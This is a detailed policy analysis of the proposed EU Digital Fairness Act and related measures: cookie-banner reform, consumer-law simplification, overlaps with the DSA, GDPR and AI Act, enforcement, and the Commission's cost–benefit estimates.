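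Of the package's changes, those to breach reporting come closest to simplification in the everyday sense. An organisation that loses personal data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A bank hit by ransomware may also have to report the attack under cybersecurity and financial rules. The Commission proposed a single online portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, where a company could report once for all these laws. It also proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report only when the risk is high. The portal would remove duplicate work while giving authorities the same information, whereas the higher threshold would reduce work by leaving lesser breaches unreported. The Council's position also includes a new approach to incident reporting, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules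 promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

The Council would keep the consent rule for cookies but exempt six purposes. These include counting visitors, measuring the performance of advertisements that match the page rather than the reader, and keeping a user's device secure. A site that used cookies only for exempt purposes could drop its banner, but one that tracks visitors across the web for advertising could not. Sites would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Germany wanted three months, with exceptions for asking sooner. EU law currently sets no fixed waiting period, so the omnibus would add a duty for websites here.

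Parliament has yet to adopt a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the political camps were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The privacy group noyb judged 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group, to be harmful to privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. The Council announced that Ireland, which holds its rotating presidency, would lead the negotiations, but Ireland's term ends in December 2026. If Parliament does adopt its position in February, Lithuania will take over a compromise that Ireland negotiated.

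### The browser signal that the Council deleted

Article 88b of the Commission's proposal was meant to make most cookie banners unnecessary. Users would choose once, in their browser or operating system, whether to allow tracking. The browser would send this choice to every website, which would have to obey it. The proposal would have given websites six months to adapt and exempted news publishers.

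The technology already exists, as Rijo (2026) describes in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*. Global Privacy Control, a one-value signal that browsers send with each page request, is legally binding in several US jurisdictions. A peer-reviewed study from May 2026 found that it could reduce the number of banners in Europe but not eliminate them unless the law changed. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent for storing information on someone's device, whatever happens to the information later, and a general objection to the sale of data does not establish whether the person consents to that storage. The Vienna University of Economics worked with noyb and others to develop a more detailed signal that lets people accept particular companies and purposes while refusing the rest.

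The Council removed Article 88b from its draft on 18 June 2026. Germany and France were among the article's opponents and warned that it would harm the European economy. Rijo's headline attributes the removal to lobbying by Google. Websites that depend on targeted advertising had reason to worry in any case, because many people who click "accept" to get rid of a banner would probably choose differently if they could decide calmly in their browser settings.

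On 10 September a coalition called "Kill the cookie banner" published an open letter asking the Irish presidency to restore Article 88b and the governments with doubts about it to reconsider. The coalition's 19 members included the European Consumer Organisation, European Digital Rights and noyb, along with businesses and academics. They also asked Parliament's two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, to find a compromise among the amendments already tabled, and the Commission to defend its proposal. The signatories did not support the rest of the package because they considered Article 88b the only "simplification" in it that would benefit people.

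Six weeks later the ambassadors confirmed the deletion, so the article can now return only through Parliament. The Commission's simplification targets count companies' administrative costs but not the time users would save by not clicking through banners.

### The consumer simplification directive

Alongside the DFA, the Commission published a second proposal, COM(2026) 1110, to simplify consumer law. It would make two changes to the Consumer Rights Directive (CRD) and amend the ePrivacy Directive.

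First, the Commission wants to simplify the information requirements for repeat purchases inside apps, according to EUbusiness. Before every contract made at a distance, a trader must give the buyer a long list of information, including the trader's identity, the total price and the right to withdraw. Afterwards it must confirm the contract in a form the buyer can keep, such as an email. A player who buys five packs of gems in one evening concludes five contracts, so the trader must do this five times. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the Commission's 2025 consultation covered repeated transactions with the same trader more generally, and gave in-app purchases only as an example. The plan now seems to leave out other repeat purchases, such as weekly grocery deliveries.

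Players would probably lose little, since they don't need to see a game company's address again each time they buy something. But the DFA's rule on real-money prices would make game companies redesign the same purchase screens anyway, and the lighter duties might save them less than the redesign costs.

The second change concerns the right to withdraw from a digital media subscription, such as a film or music service, usually within 14 days. Under current law, buyers of digital content, such as a downloaded film, lose this right once the download begins, if they agreed to that in advance. Buyers of a digital service keep the right, but may have to pay for the days they have used. A streaming subscription has features of both, and companies and consumers can disagree about which rule applies.

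In its 2025 consultation, the Commission spoke of "rebalancing" the right of withdrawal, which sounds like a shift in companies' favour. In November 2026 it promised only "clearer rules" on how to cancel within the withdrawal period. The hard case is a subscriber who watches a whole series in ten days and then withdraws. If the subscriber had to pay for those ten days, the company would be compensated and the subscriber could still leave. If the right ended with the first episode, the subscriber would be bound for the rest of the term. Both rules would be clear, but the second would weaken consumers' right of withdrawal while the DFA promises to make subscriptions easier to cancel.

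The Commission has given the ePrivacy amendment almost no publicity. The directive's full title mentions it, but the November announcement describes only the changes to the CRD. Freshfields' *Navigating the EU's Digital Fairness Act* also mentions the amendment without giving details. The amendment's effect on companies would depend on whether it covers cookies or unsolicited marketing. The Digital Omnibus would amend the same 2002 law, so Parliament and Council will handle two sets of changes to it on different timetables.

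### Relief inside the Digital Fairness Act

The DFA itself would relax a few rules. Article 7(4) concerns an "invitation to purchase", advertising that gives enough information about a product and its price for someone to buy it. Such advertising must currently include the trader's geographical address. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the DFA would drop this requirement for traders who do not sell directly to consumers, including influencers. Many influencers work from home, so the change would also protect their privacy. Buyers could still find out who is selling the product.

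The Commission would also delete Article 16e of the CRD, which covers dark patterns in financial contracts, because the DFA's general ban would replace it. National rules based on Article 16e have applied only since June 2026, so governments would be repealing rules they had just introduced. Banks and insurers would have one fewer legal text to consult, but their apps would have to meet much the same standard.

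The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. As the blog notes, the Commission left this out of Article 12, which covers only minors and sensitive data. An advertiser could still use profiling to reach adults who are lonely or short of money, as long as it did not rely on sensitive data. The general rules on unfair practices might catch the worst cases.

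These changes are modest, partly because the Commission chose measures that, according to the memorandum to its proposal, reduce burdens "without loss of consumer protection". Few duties that are expensive for companies could pass that test, because such duties usually protect someone. The Commission's web page *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* calls the package the "most significant upgrade" of EU consumer protection legislation in over 20 years, which describes its contents better than "simplification" does.

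### One regulation in place of 27 national laws

The Commission therefore bases its main claim to simplification on replacing the 27 national versions of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) with one text. A company that sells in eight countries would no longer have to check eight statutes, each with its own guidance and court decisions. When the Commission added a design to the blacklist, the ban would apply throughout the EU on the same day.

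The saving varies greatly between companies. It should be largest for medium-sized firms that are expanding abroad and cannot afford a lawyer in every country. A shop that sells only at home already knows the one national law it deals with. It would have to learn a new text and find out which of its country's old court decisions still applied, and it would benefit only if it later began to export.

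For the largest companies, which already employ lawyers across Europe, the more important change would be central enforcement. Under the DFA and its companion law on enforcement, the Commission could itself investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Current law defines these as practices that affect at least two thirds of the member states, with at least two thirds of the EU's population between them. A company could then face one investigation instead of several, but the fine could reach 6% of its worldwide turnover. In coordinated national cases, the law requires a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Most companies are too small to cause such widespread infringements and would still deal with national authorities.

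Some evidence from before the proposal supports the view that enforcement was the real motive for choosing a regulation. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *EU mulls change in key consumer protection law to strengthen enforcement* that in April 2026 a Commission official gave enforcement in the biggest cross-border cases as the reason for considering one. This suggests that the Commission would have wanted a regulation even if companies had saved nothing, though the motive does not reduce the savings.

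Much national variation would remain. Governments could still be stricter in the areas that the UCPD already exempts, such as financial services and doorstep selling. The CRD and the directive on unfair contract terms would remain directives, so a subscription company would still have to check national law on parts of its contracts. Governments would also at least have to repeal or adapt their existing implementing laws, although Freshfields writes that the DFA would need "no national implementing laws". This could be awkward in Germany, where the Act against Unfair Competition implements the UCPD but also protects businesses from each other, so legislators would have to separate the two parts.

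The case for a single text is stronger where governments have started to legislate separately. France passed a law on influencers in June 2023 that includes French equivalents of the two labels the DFA would require across the EU. French influencers would have little to change, and an agency running one campaign in ten countries could use the same labelling system in all of them. Specific EU rules would also make it harder for other governments to argue that the subject is still open to national law. These savings depend on laws that other countries might otherwise have passed, so nobody can measure them precisely.

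The Commission has not applied its own argument to the consumer simplification directive. Each country would have to transpose the directive's lighter rules into national law, while the DFA's new duties would apply directly. A game company might therefore have to start showing prices in real money across the whole EU on the same day, but could shorten the information on its purchase screens only as each country changed its law.

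## Where the new duties overlap with existing law

Even before the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) was proposed, critics complained that it would duplicate existing law. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission in the 2025 consultation that EU law already dealt with the harms in question. The argument has "surface appeal", according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, because the Digital Services Act (DSA) already bans deceptive interfaces. Three weeks before the proposal came out, Peters (2026), writing for the trade association CCIA Europe in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*, listed five laws that the DFA might duplicate: the DSA, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the Consumer Rights Directive (CRD), the GDPR and the directive on audiovisual media.

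Comparing the laws provision by provision, rather than counting them, shows where they overlap and where no rule applies today. It cannot show how much a second rule would cost a company that already complies with the first, or whether that rule would change how companies behave.

### Deceptive interfaces

The ban in Article 25 of the DSA applies only to online platforms, which are services that store users' content and make it public, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. Article 10 of the DFA would extend the ban beyond these platforms. It would also cover small platforms, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff, which the DSA exempts from its ban.

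Article 10 adds much less when compared with the UCPD. Companies would not face both laws, because the new regulation would replace the UCPD. The regulation would keep the old rules on misleading practices alongside Article 10, but this repetition would be mostly harmless.

The DFA's relationship with the DSA is less clear. The DSA's ban excludes practices covered by the UCPD. The European Commission proposes that references to the UCPD, once it is repealed, be read as references to the DFA, so the ban would not apply wherever the DFA does. But Busch and colleagues report that the DFA is meant to give way to the DSA where the two overlap. Read literally, each law would defer to the other on a practice such as a fake countdown timer on a marketplace.

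A court would probably resolve the overlap by reading the DSA's ban as excluding the countdown, which leaves it to the DFA. Consumer law and the DSA are divided in roughly this way today. Article 25 of the DSA would then cover only matters outside consumer law, such as a marketplace that manipulates the businesses selling on it. It might even cover less than it does now, because the DFA would treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, which would bring more of what happens on a social network under consumer law. Domínguez de Olazábal, who supports the new ban, also wants the legislators to clarify how it relates to the DSA.

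Cookie banners better support CCIA Europe's argument. If a shop hides the "refuse" button three screens deep, the consent it collects is probably invalid under the GDPR. The same banner could also count as a deliberately complicated way of refusing, which the DFA would blacklist. The DSA avoids this overlap by excluding practices covered by the GDPR, whereas Article 10, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, "closes the gap that the DSA deliberately left open". That gap was fairly narrow for most deceptive designs because the UCPD already applied to them, but closing it could put consent banners under both the GDPR and the DFA.

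### Personalised advertising

Article 12 overlaps less with the DSA because it exempts platforms covered by the equivalent DSA rules (Article 26(3) on sensitive data and Article 28(2) on minors). It would add a duty for a news app or a mobile game without public user content, but not for a social network.

The GDPR already protects these people's data, but new rules can restrict uses that it allows, as the DSA does. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the data protection authorities' joint board, the EDPB, explains that the DSA's ban on using sensitive data for targeted advertising applies even where the GDPR would allow the processing. For instance, explicit consent can make such processing lawful under the GDPR, but it does not lift the DSA's ban.

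Article 12 would extend this difference to other traders. Take an online pharmacy that has a customer's explicit consent to use past orders for advertising. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that such orders are health data, even for medicines sold without a prescription. The GDPR allows the pharmacy to use them for targeted advertising if the consent is valid, but Article 12 would forbid it. The DFA would therefore add to the GDPR rather than repeat it, though the distinction may matter little to a company whose lawyers have just designed its consent form.

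Small platforms and advertisers might not expect Article 12 to apply to them. Small platforms are exempt from the DSA's advertising rules, so an exception for platforms "already covered" by those rules would not protect them. The DFA would then impose duties that the DSA's legislators chose to spare them, while the simplification agenda promises its largest cuts to small companies. Advertisers could be covered because the exception is only for platforms. When a shop buys advertising on a social network, the DSA binds the network, but Article 12 could still apply to the shop's choice of audience.

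### Addictive design

Before the proposal, EU law had no settled term for addictive design. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) points out that "addictive design" had no legal definition and, unlike "dark patterns", did not appear in the recitals of any EU law. However, the DSA's recitals do mention the related idea of interfaces that may cause addictive behaviour.

The DSA addresses the subject indirectly. Very large platforms must assess and reduce serious risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. Platforms open to minors must give them a high level of safety, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend switching off autoplay and streaks for them by default. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026), from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, argues that the DSA does not directly address design that aims to maximise engagement. The off switch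 in Article 17 would address such design directly, for adults as well as children and for services that are not platforms.

The DFA is more prescriptive here than the DSA, which leaves the choice of measures largely to the platform. A very large video platform that has already reduced the risk under the DSA by other means, such as reminders to take a break, would still have to build the switch. Article 17 would change little for a platform that already offers one.

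CCIA Europe also calls the proposed EU KIDS Act a duplicate. It plainly isn't one for adults, but for children it would ban features that Article 17 would only let them turn off, and applying both rules to the same child would be confusing. Busch and colleagues report that the DFA would also give way to the KIDS Act, which resolves the conflict in theory.

The overlap is resolved only if the DFA and the KIDS Act both become law in compatible forms. If the DFA applied first, children would have the off switch until the KIDS Act's ban took effect, so companies might redesign the same screen twice. If Parliament and Council dropped the ban from the KIDS Act, the off switch would be the main specific rule for children too.

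### Chatbots and shopping agents

The AI Act places minimal obligations on customer-service chatbots unless they use manipulative practices, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Their providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The DFA would add the right to reach a human, which the AI Act does not require companies to offer.

The AI Act and the DFA overlap more on manipulation. The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that persuades a customer to keep a €9 subscription by inventing a discount deadline probably falls below that threshold. Article 10 has no such threshold, and the UCPD already prohibits such false claims. Both the AI Act and the DFA could apply in serious cases, such as a chatbot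 that drives a gambler into debt.

Shopping agents are the clearest gap, because the AI Act does not regulate what happens when an agent buys the wrong product. General contract law still applies, so the gap is in consumer protection. The gap is broadly similar for AI companions that keep people chatting. The AI Act requires disclosure that they are machines, while Article 17 would cover some interactions with them as addictive features.

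### Vulnerable consumers and data minimisation

CCIA Europe also says the DFA could conflict with existing law, for example on the test for vulnerable consumers. When a practice affects a particularly vulnerable group, authorities may judge it from the perspective of an average member of that group instead of the average consumer. Under the UCPD, the vulnerability must come from "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the DFA would refer to "disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment.

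According to Peters, the association argues that this could include addiction and financial distress, and that traders would have to foresee both. To do so, they might monitor users' behaviour and process sensitive data. That would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations may process only the personal data they need for their purpose. Albane Vannier, the association's policy manager, calls the definition "vague, dynamic, and subjective".

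Part of this complaint concerns a rule that is more than twenty years old. The UCPD already applies the test where the trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee" the effect on a vulnerable group.

A subtler change does support CCIA Europe's argument, though. The phrase about misfortune comes from Article 9(c) of the UCPD, on aggressive practices, where it applies only if the trader is aware of the misfortune and exploits it. In Article 5(3), it would apply if the trader could reasonably foresee the misfortune, so a trader could be responsible for circumstances it knew nothing about.

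Traders can foresee a vulnerability without monitoring individual consumers, because the UCPD's test concerns groups. A lender that advertises instant loans to people whose bank has turned them down can predict, by considering the product and the sales pitch, that many will be short of money. Data about one customer's overdraft would add very little to that assessment.

Articles 12 and 13 expressly address the data problem with clauses under which traders do not have to process extra data. These clauses closely follow one in Article 28 of the DSA, but they apply only to the rules on personalised advertising and prices, not to the general test in Article 5(3). CCIA Europe's objection is therefore weak on those two subjects but has some force elsewhere. Copying the clause into Article 5(3) would answer most of the objection.

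The EDPB guidelines suggest that a trader who built a database of lonely or indebted customers would struggle to justify it to data protection authorities by citing the DFA. The EDPB accepts that the DSA's duty to protect minors can justify processing personal data, but only if the company demonstrates that the processing is necessary and proportionate. It also tells platforms to avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously, and not to store users' ages permanently on the basis of Article 28 alone.

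Companies that already have such data are the most exposed. A game company that knows which players spend heavily at three in the morning could not easily claim that it had no way to foresee a player's compulsion. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that companies observe behaviour, infer people's weaknesses and adapt to them, and that exhaustion or loneliness can make almost anyone vulnerable for a time. The draft is narrower because it requires a circumstance grave enough to impair judgment. Ordinary tiredness probably wouldn't qualify but a recent bereavement might, and courts would have to decide where the line falls.

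Before the proposal, CIPL (2026), a data-policy think tank with corporate members, argued that new rules on vulnerability were unnecessary because the GDPR already gives special protection to children and sensitive data. But the GDPR governs the use of personal data, and much pressure selling uses none. For example, a website can show every visitor, including elderly people, the same false virus warning. Consumer law has to deal with such practices however strict the GDPR is.

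### Repeated prompts and security reminders

The association's other legal objection concerns one of the ten blacklisted designs. Alexandre Roure, its head of policy, says the ban on repeatedly prompting users to reconsider a choice could catch reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication, read security warnings or review privacy settings. (Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.)

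The answer depends on how Part III of Annex I defines the banned prompt. Roure describes the entry as covering prompts to reconsider a choice, and Domínguez de Olazábal describes it as covering repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. Neither description mentions an exception for security. Under either description, an app that asks a user for the fifth time to turn on a second login step comes close to the banned design. Since that design is blacklisted, the company could not defend itself by showing that the reminder was useful.

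There are still reasons to doubt that authorities would pursue such a case. The DFA covers only commercial practices towards consumers, meaning conduct connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. An app maker could argue that a security reminder is not a commercial practice, although the term is broad and includes conduct after the sale. Some of Roure's examples also do not involve repeating the same choice. A warning about a login from an unknown device responds to a new event, about which the user has made no earlier decision.

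The DSA already lists repeated requests for a choice the user has made among the practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines, and the CRD's rule on financial contracts uses almost the same words. Both texts leave more room to consider context than a blacklist does. The objection is therefore a reason to draft the ban carefully, but a poor reason to reject it, because a line limiting the ban to prompts that serve the trader's commercial interest would remove the risk.

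A clash with the Digital Omnibus seems more likely. Under the Council's version, a website could ask for cookie consent again four months after a refusal. Someone who refuses in January could see the banner again in May and, if they refuse again, in September. Whether these repeated requests are lawful or count as attempts to reverse the user's decision would depend on which law prevails. Parliament and Council will negotiate the two texts separately, so they would do well to settle this in at least one of them.

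### Who would supervise what

Vannier calls the result "an enforcement maze". The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) explains that national consumer authorities would be the main enforcers of the DFA, working together across borders under the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation. The Commission would take some of the largest cases itself. Each neighbouring law has its own supervisors. A national coordinator in each country enforces the DSA, but the Commission does most of the supervision of very large platforms. Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and market surveillance authorities enforce much of the AI Act.

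If the DFA passed as proposed, the same practice could concern several of them:

| Practice | Laws that could apply | Possible supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's cookie banner hides the refusal | GDPR, ePrivacy Directive, DFA Art. 10 | Data protection authority (in some countries also the telecoms regulator); consumer authority |
| A news app profiles known minors for advertising | GDPR, DFA Art. 12 | Data protection authority; consumer authority |
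| A social network does the same | GDPR, DSA Art. 28 | Data protection authority; DSA coordinator or the Commission |
| A very large video platform plays the next clip automatically | DSA risk duties, DFA Art. 17, and the KIDS Act for children | The Commission; consumer authority; whoever enforces the final KIDS Act |
| A chatbot manipulates a customer who wants to cancel | DFA Art. 10, AI Act if significant harm is likely, GDPR if it uses personal data | Consumer authority; market surveillance authority; data protection authority |

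Much of the overlap in enforcement already exists. Goodwin warned of parallel enforcement under the DSA and the UCPD a year before the proposal. The consumer authority in the first row can already act under the UCPD if the banner misleads people. The DFA adds a more specific ground for acting and, for Article 17, a new subject. In the largest cases it could reduce the number of supervisors, because the Commission would enforce both the DSA and the DFA against the same platform, though under different procedures.

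The overlap is harder to manage when the authorities involved are in different countries. Cases under the DSA and the GDPR usually go to the country where a company has its main EU base, which for many American technology companies is Ireland. Consumer authorities generally act for consumers in their own country. A Dutch consumer authority might therefore object to a screen that the Irish data protection authority has accepted. Neither would be obviously wrong, because the first judges the pressure on the buyer and the second judges the use of personal data. Consumers gain a second chance if one authority is slow, but companies can no longer rely on a single answer.

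The Court of Justice held in 2022 that two authorities may punish the same conduct under different laws only if clear rules make this predictable, the authorities coordinate their proceedings, and the combined penalties are proportionate. This limit concerns punishment, so a company could still have to answer two sets of questions and defend the same design twice. Designating one lead authority for each overlapping practice would help more than deleting Article 10, which would leave most of the overlap in place.

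### Two companies

Suppose a shop with six employees sells bicycle parts from its own website to customers in its own country. It counts visitors with cookies and sometimes pays a local cyclist with a large following to recommend a saddle. A second company, with 150 employees, runs a language-learning app in all 27 member states. Its free week turns into a monthly subscription. Learners, many of them teenagers, keep up a daily streak, practise with an AI conversation partner and buy gems to skip ahead.

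| | Bicycle shop | Language app |
|---|---|---|
| Duties gained | Make sure the cyclist labels paid posts; no profiling-based advertising to known minors or with sensitive data; avoid the ten blacklisted designs; let customers reach a human | All of these where relevant, plus real-money prices for gems; gems off by default for minors; no paid skipping ahead for minors; an off switch for streaks; a reminder and express confirmation after the free week |
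| Duties lost | None in the consumer package | Some of the information it must repeat for each in-app purchase |
| Possible relief elsewhere | No cookie banner, if the Council's version of the Digital Omnibus passes | Fewer national differences to check; perhaps clearer withdrawal rules |
| Supervisors | Consumer authority; data protection authority | Consumer authorities in 27 countries, or the Commission for widespread infringements; data protection authority; market surveillance authority for the AI partner; whoever enforces the KIDS Act |

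The shop would have to change less than the list of new duties suggests. If it has never used a fake countdown and the owner answers the phone, it may need only to add a clause to the cyclist's contract and spend an hour reading a summary of the law. Most of the remaining text would restate what the shop already has to do, so duplication is a fair description of its position, although one set of rules would replace the other. Disappointingly, the shop gets neither form of relief, because the exemption from giving an address covers only traders who do not sell directly and the lighter information duties cover purchases inside apps.

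Most of the new duties would not duplicate the app's existing ones. No EU law now requires it to show gem prices in this form, offer an off switch for streaks or ask again before charging someone after a free trial. The European Commission also wants to ban loot boxes, packs whose random contents players see only after paying, for minors. If the app sold surprise lessons or costumes for gems, it would have to stop selling them to teenagers. These new restrictions on how the app makes money would apply whether or not the EU simplified the related laws.

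Even a small design change could give the company another supervisor. If it added a public forum where learners posted their own stories, it might become an online platform and fall under the DSA as well. Its advertising would then be subject to the equivalent DSA rules instead of Article 12 of the DFA, and a different authority would enforce them. The consumer authorities would still supervise the gems and the free week.

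## The Commission's estimates of costs and benefits

The European Commission prepared an impact assessment to estimate what the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would cost or save across the EU. It prepares these studies for most major proposals. An impact assessment compares several ways of dealing with a problem against what would happen if the EU did nothing, estimates the costs and benefits of each, and names a preferred option. The proposal's title page lists the accompanying staff documents as SWD(2026) 1100 to 1102.

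The Commission expects consumers to save up to €13.7 billion a year and companies to pay €678 million a year, or about €20 of benefit for every euro of cost. However, the two totals may not cover the same measures, and some of the consumers' savings would be losses for traders.

### How to read the €13.7 billion

Domínguez de Olazábal, citing the impact assessment, describes the €13.7 billion as consumer detriment that the measures could prevent each year, "including the value of time lost". Consumer detriment is what people lose through a bad purchase or an unfair practice. The total therefore combines lost money with lost time that the Commission has converted into euros, but it is unclear how much of the total is time.

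Economists usually start such an estimate by asking consumers whether they had a particular problem in the past year, such as a subscription they could not cancel, and how much money and time they lost to it. They then scale the answers up to the whole population and convert the lost time into money. Finally, they judge how much of the harm the new rules would prevent.

The last two steps depend heavily on judgement. Suppose 100 million people each waste two hours a year on difficult cancellations. The harm is €2 billion if their time is valued at €10 an hour, and €4 billion at €20. If the rules prevented only half of the harm, the benefit would be €1 billion or €2 billion. The estimated benefit can therefore range from €1 billion to €4 billion, even though the number of people affected and the time they lose are the same.

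When the Commission began work on the act, its call for evidence cited a lower figure of €7.9 billion a year from the 2024 Fitness Check, which left out lost time and non-financial harm. The Fitness Check estimated the harm that consumers suffer, while the impact assessment estimates the harm that new measures would prevent, so the €5.8 billion difference between the figures is not an estimate of lost time. Since no law can prevent more harm than exists, the Commission must now put the total harm at €13.7 billion or more. It has either counted more kinds of harm or found more harm of the same kinds.

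The Commission also attributes the €13.7 billion to the whole package. EUbusiness's summary of the announcement ties the sum to "these proposals", which include the new enforcement regulation and the simplification directive as well as the DFA. Quoting €13.7 billion as the benefit of the DFA alone therefore overstates it. Much of the conduct in question is already illegal, so part of the benefit would have to come from traders obeying rules they now ignore, and stronger enforcement might achieve some of that without a DFA. The estimate would no longer hold if Parliament and Council passed the DFA but weakened the enforcement regulation.

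The words "up to" also make the figure a maximum, and EUbusiness gives no minimum. Divided among the 450 million consumers Commissioner Virkkunen mentioned at the launch, the maximum comes to an average of about €30 per person a year. Someone who rarely shops online might save nothing, while the parents of a teenager who spends heavily on game currency might save hundreds of euros.

Some of these savings would be transfers from companies to consumers. Suppose a company renews a €60 subscription that the customer has forgotten about and never uses. If the DFA prevented the renewal, the customer would keep €60 and the company would lose roughly the same amount. Consumer law exists to secure such gains, but they would make the economy as a whole hardly any richer. Lost time is different because nobody benefits from the half hour a customer spends looking for a cancel button. Saved time is therefore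 the part of the €13.7 billion that most clearly makes society better off, though it is also the hardest to price.

### What companies would pay

The Commission's estimate of the cost to companies has attracted less attention. *Digitale Fairness* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports it as €678 million a year.

An annual total like this can combine one-off costs, such as rebuilding a game's purchase screen, with recurring costs, such as paying customer-service staff. Analysts often do this by spreading the one-off costs over several years. It is unclear how the €678 million divides between the two, and whether the Commission has already subtracted what companies would save through lighter information duties.

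The total cost to EU traders could be modest and still fall heavily on a few business models. An average would obscure this, just as it obscures differences among consumers. If a million traders shared the cost equally, each would pay €678 a year. The bicycle shop with six employees might pay less because it has little to change, while the language app would have to redesign its trial, streaks and gem shop.

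The Fitness Check put the cost of complying with three existing consumer directives at no more than €737 million a year, according to EOC's *Commission evaluation shows the benefits and limitations of online consumer protection laws*. If the estimate for the DFA counts the same kinds of cost, the new duties would almost double that amount. But the estimates may well count different costs, because the two studies had different purposes and the DFA would replace one of the three directives.

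Estimates of compliance costs normally include what a company spends to follow a rule but not the income it loses by giving up a practice. A game company barred from selling faster progress to fourteen-year-olds could easily lose more in sales than it spends on reprogramming its shop. If the Commission followed the usual approach, its estimate of €678 million understates what companies stand to lose. But counting all the lost income would mean treating the profit from a deceptive renewal as something the law ought to protect. A fair calculation would have to separate income that depends on deceiving or pressuring people from income earned from willing customers.

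Economists and industry representatives had asked for something like this before the proposal. In a comment published by Mondaq, economists with experience as regulators and advisers wrote that design choices can reflect "legitimately conflicting consumer and business needs", giving hidden fees and subscription cancellation as examples. The point is reasonable, since an extra screen before cancellation may be an obstacle but may also stop someone from accidentally deleting years of stored photographs. A model that treats every extra click as harm would count the screen as harmful in both cases.

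An industry opinion article in Euronews (2025) made a bolder version of this argument. It complained that the Commission had never weighed the €7.9 billion against the benefits of the practices it wanted to regulate, and estimated that personalised advertising brings EU businesses €100 billion or more in additional sales. That estimate has little bearing on the present text, because Article 12 would not restrict most personalised advertising to adults and only a small part of those sales could be at stake. Some of the sales are also ones that one company wins from another.

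### The "one in, one out" rule

Since 2022, the Commission has applied a "one in, one out" rule, under which it must offset new administrative costs by removing equivalent ones, normally in the same policy area. It also estimates what companies will spend on adapting their products and services, but it does not have to offset that spending.

Several of the DFA's duties would probably count as administrative because they consist of informing people. Examples are the label on an influencer's post, the price of gems in real money and the reminder at the end of a free trial. The reliefs in the consumer simplification directive belong to the same policy area, so the Commission can use them to offset these duties. The rule may be one reason a package of new obligations came with a simplification directive.

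The duties likely to cost the most fall largely outside the rule because they change the service itself. They include building an off switch for autoplay, disabling virtual currencies for minors and employing people to answer customers. If, for example, a quarter of the €678 million were administrative, the Commission would need to find about €170 million of savings to comply with its own rule, and could leave the other €508 million without any offset.

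The size of the savings remains unclear, so it is impossible to tell whether these narrow reliefs balance the new administrative costs.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of Commission officials and outside experts, reviews the draft impact assessment before the Commission adopts a major proposal. If the Board's opinion is negative, the draft normally goes back for revision.

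A joint letter from trade associations (DigitalEurope, 2026) said in March that the Board had found the evidence for the DFA insufficiently robust. The letter cites the Board's October 2024 opinion on the Fitness Check. That opinion could not have assessed the €13.7 billion estimate, which the Commission published two years later. The criticism is still somewhat relevant, because the Commission relies on the Fitness Check for its account of what is wrong with the current rules.

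The Commission gathered more material in the meantime. Besides the public consultation, it sent stakeholders two detailed questionnaires for the impact assessment, according to the newsletter item *Commission Publishes DFA Consultation Summary Report*. The Board's 2026 opinion should show whether this was enough to satisfy it. The proposal's title page lists a document numbered SEC(2026) 1100, in the same series as the 2024 opinion. Serious reservations in the 2026 opinion would undermine the new estimates far more than the passage cited by the trade associations does.

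### Options that the Commission rejected or dropped

Concern for business most visibly affected the proposal's rule on addictive design. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission rejected switching addictive features off by default for everyone, partly because it was concerned that this could disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

The two concerns are hard to reconcile. If most adults valued autoplay, they would turn it back on and companies would lose little. Turning it off by default would seriously disrupt a business only if many users left it off. Some of those users would like the feature but dislike settings menus, and the stricter rule would make them worse off. Others would find that they did not miss it. The case for the Commission's choice depends on the size of each group, which an experiment that randomly varied the default could measure.

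The public consultation provides only weak evidence on this. Among respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted consumers to opt in to such features, which means the features would be off by default. That percentage excludes everyone who opposed EU action, so if 80% of all respondents had supported it, for example, the 58% would be 46% of the total.

The respondents also chose to take part, and the European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) warns that the responses are not a representative sample of the EU population. People who feel strongly about a subject are more likely to answer, and campaign groups and trade associations encourage their members to do so. The same caution applies to the broad support for binding rules on dark patterns and addictive design in the Commission's summary. A consultation is useful for collecting arguments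 and finding cases that officials had not thought of, but its percentages do not measure what most Europeans want. The 58% does suggest that opt-in had substantial support among people who wanted the EU to act, so requests from those people do not explain why the Commission chose the milder rule.

The wider ban on advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities was still in the preferred option but is not in Article 12. A wish to spare advertisers could explain the omission, as could the difficulty of deciding who is vulnerable without collecting more data about everyone. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog does not give the reason.

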